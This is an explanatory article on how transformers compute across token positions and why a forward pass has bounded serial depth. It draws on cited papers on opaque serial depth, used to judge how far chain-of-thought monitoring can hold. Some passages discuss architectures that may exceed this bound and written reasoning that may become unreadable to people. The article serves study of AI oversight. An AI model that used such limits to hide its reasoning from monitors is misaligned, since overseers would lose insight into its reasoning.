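# Serial computation across token positions in transformers: what later positions can build on earlier ones

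## How a transformer reads a text and what it stores at each position

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in a text as a sequence of small units called tokens and, at each position, estimates which token comes next. To do this, it computes a stack of intermediate results at every position, and its calculations at later positions can use these results. In serial computation across token positions, a result at one position feeds a calculation at a later position, whose result feeds another calculation further on.

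The possible length of these chains matters for human oversight of AI systems. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) starts from the idea that a transformer can carry out long reasoning only by writing it down, where people can read it, because a single run through the network can perform only a limited number of steps in a row. That limit depends on which stored results each part of the network can reach.

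### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A token's position is its place in the text. For example, if each symbol is one token, the text "3 + 4 =" has "3" at position 1, "+" at position 2, "4" at position 3 and "=" at position 4.

The model looks up each token in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every entry in the vocabulary. The vector for the token at position $i$ is its embedding, $h_i^{(0)}$. The model then applies $L$ layers in sequence, and each layer computes a new vector for every position from the previous layer's vectors. The vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$.

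These vectors are large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, 61 layers, and hidden states of 7,168 numbers each. The model therefore computes 61 hidden states of that size for even a single comma.

After the last layer, the model compares $h_i^{(L)}$ with a vector for each token in the vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into predicted probabilities for the token at position $i+1$.

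### Attention and the causal mask

Each layer consists of an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. The feed-forward step processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

For attention, the layer multiplies hidden states from the layer below by three learned matrices. In the notation of Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, slightly simplified, position $j$ gets a query and every position $i$ gets a key and a value:

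$$q_j = W_Q\,h_j^{(l-1)}, \qquad k_i = W_K\,h_i^{(l-1)}, \qquad v_i = W_V\,h_i^{(l-1)}$$

The query at position $j$ is then matched against the keys, and the match decides how much of each value flows to $j$:

$$a_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le j}\exp(q_j \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_j = \sum_{i \le j} a_{ji}\,v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights $a_{ji}$ are positive and add up to one, so $o_j$ is a weighted average of values. Suppose position 3 in the example has a score of 2 for "3", 0 for "+" and 1 for itself. The weights are then 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the value from position 1 makes up two thirds of the average. Saying that one position "reads" another is shorthand for this operation.

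The layer adds the outcome to what position $j$ already had, and the feed-forward step adds its own contribution:

$$\tilde h_j = h_j^{(l-1)} + W_O\,o_j, \qquad h_j^{(l)} = \tilde h_j + \mathrm{FFN}(\tilde h_j)$$

These formulas leave out the multiple attention heads that real models run in parallel in each layer, the rescaling of vectors, and the rotation of queries and keys that encodes their positions in the text. Some new models also modify attention. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro saves memory by merging the keys and values of neighbouring positions, in groups of 4 in some layers and 128 in others. Its layers still take their input from the layer below and from earlier positions, which is what matters here.

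The condition $i \le j$ in the sums is the causal mask, which lets a position read only itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, position 3 could read the token at position 4, which is the token it has to predict, and training would teach the model only to copy.

An equally important effect of the mask is that adding text at the end leaves every earlier hidden state unchanged, because no information flows from later positions to earlier ones. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) contrasts causal models on this point with BERT, an older model whose attention runs in both directions. Cutting a sentence short changes BERT's hidden states for the remaining words.

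### A grid of four tokens and three layers

A model with three layers computes twelve hidden states for "3 + 4 =". Laid out with positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top, they form a grid:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token to predict** | + | 4 | = | 7 |
| **Layer 3** | $h_1^{(3)}$ | $h_2^{(3)}$ | $h_3^{(3)}$ | $h_4^{(3)}$ |
| **Layer 2** | $h_1^{(2)}$ | $h_2^{(2)}$ | $h_3^{(2)}$ | $h_4^{(2)}$ |
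| **Layer 1** | $h_1^{(1)}$ | $h_2^{(1)}$ | $h_3^{(1)}$ | $h_4^{(1)}$ |
| **Embedding** | $h_1^{(0)}$ | $h_2^{(0)}$ | $h_3^{(0)}$ | $h_4^{(0)}$ |
| **Input token** | 3 | + | 4 | = |

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, draw the same kind of picture, in which each cell depends on the cell directly below it and the cells below and to its left. Because no cell depends on another in its own row, the model can fill in a whole row at once. It works row by row from the bottom up, rather than word by word as a person would.

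In the first row, $h_1^{(1)}$ can draw only on the token "3", while $h_3^{(1)}$ can draw on "3", "+" and "4", so position 3 may hold both numbers and the plus sign after one layer. Suppose the feed-forward step of layer 2 then computes the sum, so that $h_3^{(2)}$ encodes the total, seven. Layer 3 makes its keys and values from row 2, so at position 4 it can read the sum from position 3 and use it to predict "7".

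Now suppose the sum appears one layer later, in $h_3^{(3)}$. Position 4 cannot read it, because its highest cell, $h_4^{(3)}$, reads row 2, where the sum does not exist yet. The model would have to compute the sum again at position 4, or fail. Results in the top row are used only for the prediction at their own position. Each read from another position also uses one layer, so a chain of such reads within one run can be no longer than the number of layers.

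### The key-value cache

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. Suppose that after a forward pass over "3 + 4 =", the model produces "7" as the next token. Continuing from there requires a fifth column in the grid. Because of the mask, running all five tokens through the network again would leave the first four columns unchanged. The model therefore only has to compute the three new cells, provided that the keys and values of the earlier positions have been stored.

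The key-value cache stores the keys and values. In the small grid, it holds twelve pairs, one for each of the four positions in each of the three layers. The layers compute these pairs from the embeddings and rows 1 and 2, so the top row contributes nothing to the cache. The fifth token adds three more pairs.

Caching saves more computation as the text gets longer. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) estimates that producing one more token without a cache takes computation on the order of $LT^2$ for $L$ layers and $T$ earlier tokens, since every position has to attend to every earlier one again. With a cache, only the new position has to do this, and the attention computation falls to the order of $LT$.

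What the model stores at each position takes up memory. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 139,264 bytes per token, or about 139 megabytes for a text of a thousand tokens.

The model can recompute everything in the cache, because the formulas above make keys and values fixed functions of the hidden states. Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens with and without the cache, always taking the most probable token, and produced identical text every time.

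Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) got a different answer in *The Illusion of Equivalence*. They ran three models on grade-school maths problems with 16-bit numbers, for up to 128 tokens per answer, and the cached and uncached runs produced different text in every case. This happened because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and the two methods add in different orders. When two tokens score almost the same, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and the texts differ from there. With 32-bit numbers, the two methods always picked the same tokens. Caching therefore changes the output in practice, but only through rounding error, and it gives the model no extra information or steps of computation.

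### Reading a document, reading a prompt, generating text

The same network works under quite different conditions depending on where its input tokens come from.

In pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of existing text, the whole document is known in advance. One forward pass handles all positions together, and every position makes a prediction. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss at position $i$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next:

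$$\mathrm{loss}_i = -\ln P(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

Training averages these losses over positions 1 to $T-1$ and adjusts the model's weights to lower the average. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. In the document "3 + 4 = 7", the loss at position 2 will nearly always be high, since almost any number can follow a plus sign, but the loss at position 4 can be very low. The loss at position 4 also affects what the model learns to compute at positions 1 to 3, because position 4 reads their keys and values. For this reason, Monea and colleagues describe each hidden state as having two roles.

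During pretraining, the next input is always the next token in the document, whatever the model predicted. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) traces this method, called teacher forcing, to Williams and Zipser in 1989. If the document reads "3 + 4" and the model's best guess after "3 +" is "5", position 3 still gets "4". The wrong guess raises the loss but has no other effect on the pass. Because no input depends on the model's predictions, right or wrong, all positions can run in parallel.

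A finished model reads a prompt, the text that a user sends it, in much the same way. All the tokens are available at the start, so one forward pass can process them together. The software computes no loss and uses only the prediction at the last position, but it keeps the keys and values for processing later tokens.

During generation, the model samples a token from its prediction, and this token goes back in at the bottom of the grid as the input at the next position. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, describes how the new position reads all the cached keys and values, from the prompt and from the tokens generated so far, and then adds one entry per layer. The next token goes through the same steps.

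During generation, a result from the top layer does get back to the bottom, but only through the chosen token, which carries little information. Picking one token out of 128,000 conveys about 17 bits, while the hidden state behind the choice has thousands of numbers. Information can still accumulate over many tokens. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that generating $T$ tokens sends information through $T$ forward passes one after another. A model therefore makes about a thousand sequential passes to write a thousand-token essay, but only one pass to read the same essay in pretraining.

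### What bounds a reading

A position can read only what is inside the same context window, the maximum number of tokens the model handles as one sequence. Pretraining often uses much shorter sequences than the finished model accepts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's developers began training it on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then raised the length in stages to 16,000, 64,000 and one million.

Document boundaries can further limit which earlier tokens a position can attend to. Most documents are shorter than a training sequence, so developers pack several into one. With only a causal mask, tokens in one document can then attend to unrelated documents earlier in the sequence. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* reports that GPT-3's developers allowed this for efficiency. Many newer training setups restrict each token's attention to its own document. Monea and colleagues do this in their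 experiments, and DeepSeek trained V3 without such a mask but introduced one with V4.

Long documents have the opposite problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on fixed sequences of 16,000 tokens. The developers cut longer documents to fit and shuffle the pieces, so pieces of the same document end up far apart. A book of 100,000 tokens becomes at least seven pieces. When the model trains on the piece with the tenth chapter, it has no keys or values from the ninth.

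In standard pretraining this holds between any two sequences. The software discards the hidden states, keys and values once they are no longer needed to compute the loss and the weight changes. When a company runs a finished model, a server may keep the cache for a prompt and reuse it for other requests that begin with the same words, as *Tutti* (2026) explains. In pretraining, only the weights connect one sequence to the next, and they change slowly. For most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training, a single update pooled the losses from tens of millions of tokens.

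## Why the chain of dependent steps in one reading cannot exceed the number of layers

Every position in a context window can read all the positions before it. But in a standard transformer, whenever a position uses an earlier result, the outcome is computed one layer higher, so a chain of such steps cannot be longer than the number of layers, $L$. The model therefore cannot reason further and further as a text goes on by having each position build on the conclusions of the last.

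### Every step goes up one layer

The proof needs only one feature of the formulas for attention and the feed-forward step. To compute $h_j^{(l)}$, the model uses hidden states from layer $l-1$, at position $j$ and earlier positions, and nothing else:

$$h_j^{(l)} = F_l\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, h_2^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_j^{(l-1)}\big)$$

Here $F_l$ stands for everything that layer $l$ does. We can draw the grid of hidden states with an arrow from each input of this formula to its result. The arrow from position $j$ goes straight up, and the arrows from earlier positions go up and to the right. No arrow goes down, to the left, or sideways within a row.

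Embeddings are in layer 0, and each arrow in a chain raises the layer number by exactly one. A chain that starts at an embedding can therefore have at most $L$ arrows, because layer $L$ is the last. A chain that starts in a higher layer or stops before layer $L$ is shorter. This limit does not depend on the number of tokens $T$.

In a recurrent network, an older design, each position also passes its hidden state to the same layer at the next position, which adds a sideways arrow between neighboring cells in each row. With these arrows, the longest chain in the grid of four tokens and three layers would have six arrows, three up and three across, and every further token would add one. Transformers omit the sideways arrows for speed, since without them a computer can fill in a whole row at once.

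The order of computation can obscure this. When a model generates text, the software fills in the grid column by column, so it finishes $h_3^{(3)}$ before it starts on position 4. But $h_4^{(3)}$ still takes its input from row 2, so it does not use $h_3^{(3)}$.

### Total work, number of paths and length of the longest path

The model does more computation on a longer text. It computes $T \times L$ hidden states, and each can use information from every earlier position.

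The number of routes that information can take grows much faster. In the small grid, a route from the first token's embedding to the last position's top hidden state goes through position 1 in row 0, some position $a$ in row 1, some position $b$ in row 2, and position 4 in row 3. It can never move left, so $1 \le a \le b \le 4$. Ten pairs $(a, b)$ meet this condition:

(1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (1,4), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4), (3,3), (3,4), (4,4)

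The pair (3,3) is the route from the addition example, in which position 4 reads the sum from position 3. With (1,1), information about the first token stays at position 1 for two layers, and then position 4 reads it directly. All ten routes have three steps.

There is a general formula for this count. *There are two distinct information highways in the transformer architecture*, an online essay, starts from the observation that information must move up by $n$ layers and right by $m$ positions, and can make these moves in any order. This gives $\binom{m+n}{n}$ paths. Between the first and the last of three attention steps there are two moves up, and between the first and the last of four positions there are three moves right, so the formula gives $\binom{5}{2} = 10$. For a text of $T$ tokens and a model of $L$ layers, the number of paths from the first token to the last prediction is

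$$\binom{T+L-2}{L-1}$$

In a model with three layers, the quantities develop as follows:

| Tokens in the text | Hidden states to compute | Paths from first token to last prediction | Steps in each path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| 8 | 24 | 36 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 500,500 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | about 500 billion | 3 |

With 61 layers and a thousand tokens, there are about $7 \times 10^{98}$ paths, but each has only 61 steps.

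Token positions in a transformer are like clerks who work in rounds, with one round per layer. In each round, every clerk reads the notes that the clerks to the left wrote in the previous round, then writes a new note. Adding clerks increases the amount of work done and the number of ways notes can combine, but not the number of rounds. A few rounds are enough for some problems, and Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that for two important ones the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. Other problems seem to need a long sequence of steps, and extra clerks help little with those.

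### The idea that a long text lets a model think for longer

The number of layers limits the chain of dependent steps in one reading, however long the text is. People who know how attention works still get this wrong, usually for an understandable reason. In one online discussion, a participant had assumed that the model does nearly all its work from scratch at each position and makes little use of earlier tokens. When someone pointed out that a position can also read the hidden states computed at earlier positions, the participant accepted the correction but wrongly concluded that a model must be able to process a text in greater and greater depth as the text grows.

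Another participant objected to that second step. In a diagram with positions A, B and C, the second-layer cell at C takes input from the first-layer cells at A, B and C, but not from the second-layer cells at A and B. When asked how this fitted with published pseudocode, which passes the whole row to the left into attention, the participant wrote out the layers to show that each layer's output depends only on the previous layer's output. The program's loop runs $L$ times, once per layer, so the longest chain of dependent steps is $L$ layers long regardless of the length of the text.

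The first participant then retracted the claim about growing depth but kept part of the correction. The original view was also wrong, because a model keeps most of its earlier work and can reuse it, but it lacks additional steps for building on that work.

Position 4 can read the sum from position 3, so it can use its own first two layers for something else. A position late in a book can combine thousands of such results. But a result that took 40 layers to compute at an early position is available to later positions only from layer 41 onwards. In a model with 61 layers, that leaves at most 21 further steps, whether the later position is the next one or a hundred thousand tokens away.

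### What changes when the model samples a token

When a sampled token becomes the next input, a chain can continue from the top row back to the bottom. In the small grid, it can run through three layers, pass through the token "7", and run through three layers again, for six layer steps. After $n$ sampled tokens, the limit is $(n+1)L$ layer steps. A model with 61 layers that has generated 1,000 tokens can therefore have up to 61,061 sequential layer steps leading to its next prediction.

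Pretraining offers no such continuation, because teacher forcing takes the "7" from the document whatever the model predicted.

A sampled token carries little information from the last layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a token can carry at most about 17 bits ($\log_2$ of 128,000), while a hidden state in DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 114,688 bits if each number has 16 bits, more than 6,700 times as much. Most tokens carry far less than 17 bits, because the model would have to consider all 128,000 tokens equally likely to reach that maximum. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 carries only 0.15 bits.

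The model carries more than this one token from one pass to the next, because later positions can also read the stored internal states. A commenter on the forum post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* makes this point against an estimate of about ten bits of short-term memory. The commenter adds that reading these states is also limited, because there are only around a hundred layers to work with.

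Information therefore has two routes to later positions. The key-value cache carries far more information than the sampled token, but only to higher layers, whereas the token is fed back in at layer 0. For many tasks, the little that a token carries is enough. A model that adds up a long column of numbers can write down each subtotal in one or a few tokens, and then has all its layers available for the next addition. The original numbers are still in the cache, so the token does not have to carry them.

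This limit holds only for standard transformers. In the forum post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026), MBaert accepts that ordinary models can return results from later layers to earlier ones only through written reasoning, but argues that some designs that reuse cache entries across depths can exceed the limit.

### Measuring depth in elementary operations

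So far, a "step" has meant a whole layer, but what counts as a layer is partly conventional. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether rescaling vectors should count as a separate layer, and whether an attention layer should count as deeper than a simple matrix multiplication. To avoid such questions, they use circuit depth, a measure from computational complexity theory.

A circuit breaks a calculation into small operations called gates. Here, a gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that do not depend on each other can run at the same time without adding depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three levels, with four additions in the first level, two in the second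 and one in the third. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ levels, rounded up.

The paper gives the example of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer needs one multiplication and one activation function, so its depth is 2. The second needs a multiplication, two levels of addition to sum four numbers, and an activation, so its depth is 4. The output needs a multiplication and two levels of addition, so its depth is 3. The whole network therefore has a depth of 9, although it performs far more than nine operations.

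Many different circuits can compute the same function, and some are deeper than necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define the depth of a network $f$ with $S$ weights as the smallest depth that any circuit of reasonable size can achieve:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C \text{ of size polynomial in } S}\ \ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

The restriction on size rules out circuits that store the answer to every possible input in a lookup table. Such a circuit could replace any calculation and be fairly shallow, but its size would grow exponentially with the length of the input.

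Opaque serial depth is this measure applied between points at which people can read what the model is doing. Those points have to be chosen, and for ordinary language models Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose the input and output tokens. Each new token therefore ends one opaque stretch and begins another. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning may carry out very many steps in a row, but its opaque serial depth is still that of one forward pass over the full length of the text.

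To bound the depth of such a pass, let $D$ be the number of entries in a hidden state. Matrix multiplications within a layer involve sums over about $D$ numbers, which take on the order of $\log D$ levels. Attention also adds up contributions from up to $T$ positions, which takes on the order of $\log T$ levels. The layers run one after another, so the total is

$$O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

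where $O$ means "up to a constant factor". The length of the text does appear here, unlike in the count of layer steps. It comes in only because adding up more numbers takes a few more levels.

### How little a longer text adds in Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the bound by hand for four models in Google's Gemma 3 family:

| Model | Layers | Bound for a text of $T$ tokens | Bound at maximum length |
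|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

The formula for the largest model, with 27 billion weights, comes from adding up its parts. In 52 of its 62 layers, attention covers only the most recent 1,024 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 185. The other ten layers attend to the whole text and have a depth of $165 + 2\log_2 T$ each. The factor of 2 arises because attention adds over all positions twice, once to make the weights sum to one and once to average the values. The lookup of the embeddings and the final prediction contribute another 52:

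$$52 \times 185 + 10 \times (165 + 2\log_2 T) + 52 = 11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

The bound is 11,522 levels for a text of 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for the maximum of 128,000 tokens, with the logarithm rounded up to 17. Making the text 125 times as long therefore adds 140 levels, or 1.2 percent. Each doubling of the length adds 20 levels, so doubling the bound from 11,522 would take about 576 further doublings of the length. But sampling a single token and reading it back allows another pass of more than 11,000 levels.

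The number of layers makes a much larger difference. All four models have between 170 and 190 levels per layer, so counting layers gives nearly the same ranking as the elaborate calculation. The number of weights matters less. The 27B model has about 27 times as many weights as the 1B model but is only 2.6 times as deep.

All the figures in the table are upper bounds on the true depth. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is practically impossible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues constructed one circuit that computes the right function and measured its depth. Another circuit could compute the same function with less depth.

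The count depends on the choice of circuit. The team's automatic calculator gives 14,856 levels for the 27B model, 27 percent more than the calculation by hand, because it follows the program code literally. For example, if the code adds up a list of products and then adds a constant, the calculator counts the last addition as an extra level, although the constant could have been one more item in the list.

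Even the exact depth would give only the longest chain the architecture permits, because the calculation does not depend on what the weights have learned. A trained model may use much shorter chains for most of what it does.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the calculator to compare architectures. They designed a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the feed-forward units run for each token, and obtained a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Their evidence here is weaker for the conclusion they draw, that mixture-of-experts models are likely shallower, because their model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. That difference accounts for about half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Their model also has smaller hidden states, and they calculated its depth for a text of only 512 tokens.

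### A fixed rule for what counts as readable

This measure depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to judgment. They suggest two tests. The first is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking at the point alone, and the second is whether training pushed the output there towards human-written text, without strong pressure in other directions.

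Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second test into a fixed rule. Their work comes from Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety. They call a point "natural-language-rooted" if it meets these conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
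- The model can still output only tokens that got their meaning from this training, apart from a few special tokens with a known meaning.
- The developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different type of data.

Ordinary sampled tokens meet all of these conditions. Feeding the entire final hidden state back in as the next input does not, because the output is no longer restricted to tokens. Feeding back a blend of several tokens' embeddings doesn't meet them either, because such blends acquired no meaning during pretraining.

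Sheffield and colleagues also stress that the rule implies no gradient may pass backwards from later computation through a readable point. Gradients are the signals training uses to change each weight. In current models, the sampling step already blocks them. Without that barrier, training could directly shape the output into whatever is most useful to the next pass, whether or not people can understand it.

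They call the longest path between points of this kind the NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node-separated". An advantage of their rule is that a developer can work out a model's NLS depth from the architecture and the training plan before training it. The drawback is that if the model's written reasoning turns into gibberish during ordinary training, its tokens still count as readable and its NLS depth stays the same. A low NLS depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, which people may not be able to understand.

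Sheffield and colleagues also let each gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can do what takes several in the earlier system. They get a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 4,490 in the earlier paper. The difference comes from the choice of gates and a more tightly optimised circuit, so absolute figures from the two papers are not comparable. The Redwood team recommends that developers who keep their architecture secret report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth.

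For a standard transformer in which every layer attends to the whole text, their paper gives a rule of thumb, with $d$ for the length of a hidden state and $S$ for the number of tokens:

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With $d = 4{,}000$, the expression in parentheses is 65 for a single token and 95 for a billion tokens. So even without Gemma's short attention windows, making the text a billion times longer raises the depth by less than half.

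### How depth has grown in open-weight models

Sheffield and colleagues measured the NLS depth of a range of open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights). NLS depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. It is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for each token, raised to the power of 0.26, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters has only about twice the NLS depth. None of the open-weight models that write out their reasoning exceeds an NLS depth of 17,000.

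The paper projects this trend forward. If developers follow the usual recipe, active parameters grow with the square root of training compute, so depth grows with roughly the eighth root of compute. Training compute for leading models has increased about fivefold per year. At that rate, depth would grow 22 percent per year and double every three to four years. This projection comes from a fitted curve and assumes that developers keep building standard transformers.

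Two recent models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are unusually deep for their number of layers. Kimi-K3 replaces part of its attention with a running memory that it updates from token to token. Sheffield and colleagues consider its extra depth a real but moderate reason for concern. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high value to a flaw in their measure. In each of its 61 layers, that model twice runs a repetitive rescaling procedure with a depth of about 100, for a total of about 12,200 levels. Each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could hardly contain any reasoning.

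Companies with closed models rarely disclose enough for outsiders to do the same calculation. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice the depth of the deepest open one, but how far this reassurance applies to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is disputed.

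## What a fixed number of layers can compute over a long text

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass, but a model with 61 layers may still be able to follow an argument of more than 61 steps, because the usual way of solving a problem may take far more steps than the problem requires. People do many tasks one step at a time that a machine working on all parts at once could finish in a few rounds.

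### Five cups and eight swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E, and a text lists eight swaps, each of which exchanges the cups in two slots:

| Swap | Slots exchanged | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | B C D A E |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | C B D A E |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | C B D E A |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | C D B E A |
| 7 | 1 and 5 | A D B E C |
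| 8 | 3 and 4 | A D E B C |

Working through the list in order takes eight steps, because each row depends on the one before.

We can also combine neighbouring swaps before looking at any cup. Swaps 1 and 2 together always have the same effect: slot 1 gets the cup from slot 2, slot 2 gets the cup from slot 3, slot 3 gets the cup from slot 1, and the other cups stay. We can write this as 23145, where each digit gives the slot that a cup comes from. All eight swaps then take three rounds:

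| Round | Combined swaps and their effects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2: 23145; 3–4: 21435; 5–6: 13254; 7–8: 52431 |
| 2 | 1–4: 32415; 5–8: 43521 |
| 3 | 1–8: 14523 |

Applying the effect 14523 to A B C D E gives A D E B C, the same row as before. The combinations within a round do not depend on each other, so they can all happen at once. Each round doubles the number of swaps that one result covers. Sixteen swaps therefore take four rounds, and 100,000 swaps take 17, since $2^{17}$ is 131,072.

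In a transformer, each token position can do this for the swaps up to its own. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write out the scheme. After round $r$, position $t$ holds the combined effect of the last $2^r$ swaps up to and including swap $t$, or of all of them if there are fewer. With one token per swap, the positions hold the following stretches:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
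|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After round 3** | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 1–7 | 1–8 |
| **After round 2** | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| **After round 1** | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
| **Input** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Position 8 reads position 7 in round 1, position 6 in round 2 and position 4 in round 3. The whole table takes 17 combinations, compared with eight steps in the ordinary method, so the model does more work to finish in fewer rounds.

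Most of these partial results do not show where any cup is. After round 2, for example, position 6 holds the effect of swaps 3 to 6. It holds the row after swap 6 only from round 3, when it reads the effect of swaps 1 and 2 from position 2.

A round may need several layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers are enough to track the cups through $n$ swaps, which is 17 layers for eight swaps and 73 for 100,000. The formula covers up to 64 swaps with 32 layers, 16,384 with 61, and 262,144 with 80. (The paper's introduction gives 107 swaps for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, but those figures omit the formula's rounding.) The proof shows that suitable weights exist at these depths, and a more efficient construction might need fewer layers.

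### Tasks that need no extra layers for longer texts

The row of cups is an example of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them with each token it reads. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so this machine has 120 states. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can track any finite automaton through $T$ tokens with a number of layers that grows only as $\log T$. They call such solutions shortcuts.

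For many automata, the number of layers need not grow as the text gets longer. For example, to work out whether a light is on after its switch has been flipped many times, a model only needs to check whether the number of flips is odd. Attention adds up contributions from all positions at once, so one layer can count the flips and do this check. Liu and colleagues also found that two layers are enough for a slightly modified transformer to track a walker who moves left and right between two walls.

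Even tracking three cups takes only a fixed number of layers, using a method that Li and colleagues describe. If the cups stand at the corners of a triangle, every rearrangement is a turn by zero, one or two thirds of a circle, possibly with a flip. The model first counts the flips before each step. It then adds up the turns, subtracting any that follow an odd number of flips, and takes the remainder after dividing by three. Both steps are forms of counting, so the number of layers they need doesn't depend on the number of swaps.

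Liu and colleagues use the Krohn-Rhodes theorem from algebra, which splits automata into simple parts. They show that a fixed number of layers is enough if every part is either a counter that resets after a fixed count or a memory cell that a token can overwrite. The automaton for five cups does not split into such parts, and they expect that no fixed number of layers is enough for it.

### The class TC⁰

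That expectation comes from circuit complexity, the theory behind the depth counts in the previous section. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) recommends analyzing transformers with circuits rather than the older classification of problems by grammar type, because a transformer is itself a parallel machine of fixed depth.

$TC^0$ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of levels for inputs of any length. In these circuits, the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. As He and colleagues note, such a gate lets a circuit count within a single level. Adding up $T$ numbers then takes a fixed number of levels instead of about $\log_2 T$. Sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers are both in $TC^0$.

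In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in $TC^0$ in one forward pass. They assume that each number in the model has on the order of $\log n$ bits for a text of $n$ tokens, which is enough to identify any position but not to encode the whole text in one vector. They suspect that any architecture as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

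Tracking five cups belongs to $NC^1$, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a number of levels that grows as $\log n$. It is among the hardest problems in $NC^1$, so if $TC^0$ circuits, which have a fixed number of levels, could track five cups, they could solve every problem in $NC^1$ and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists think they are not.

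What one pass can compute also depends on how many bits the model uses per number. Real models use 16 or 32, however long the text is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that with such fixed precision one pass stays within $AC^0$, a smaller class whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but no majority gates. These circuits cannot decide whether a very long string has more ones than zeros.

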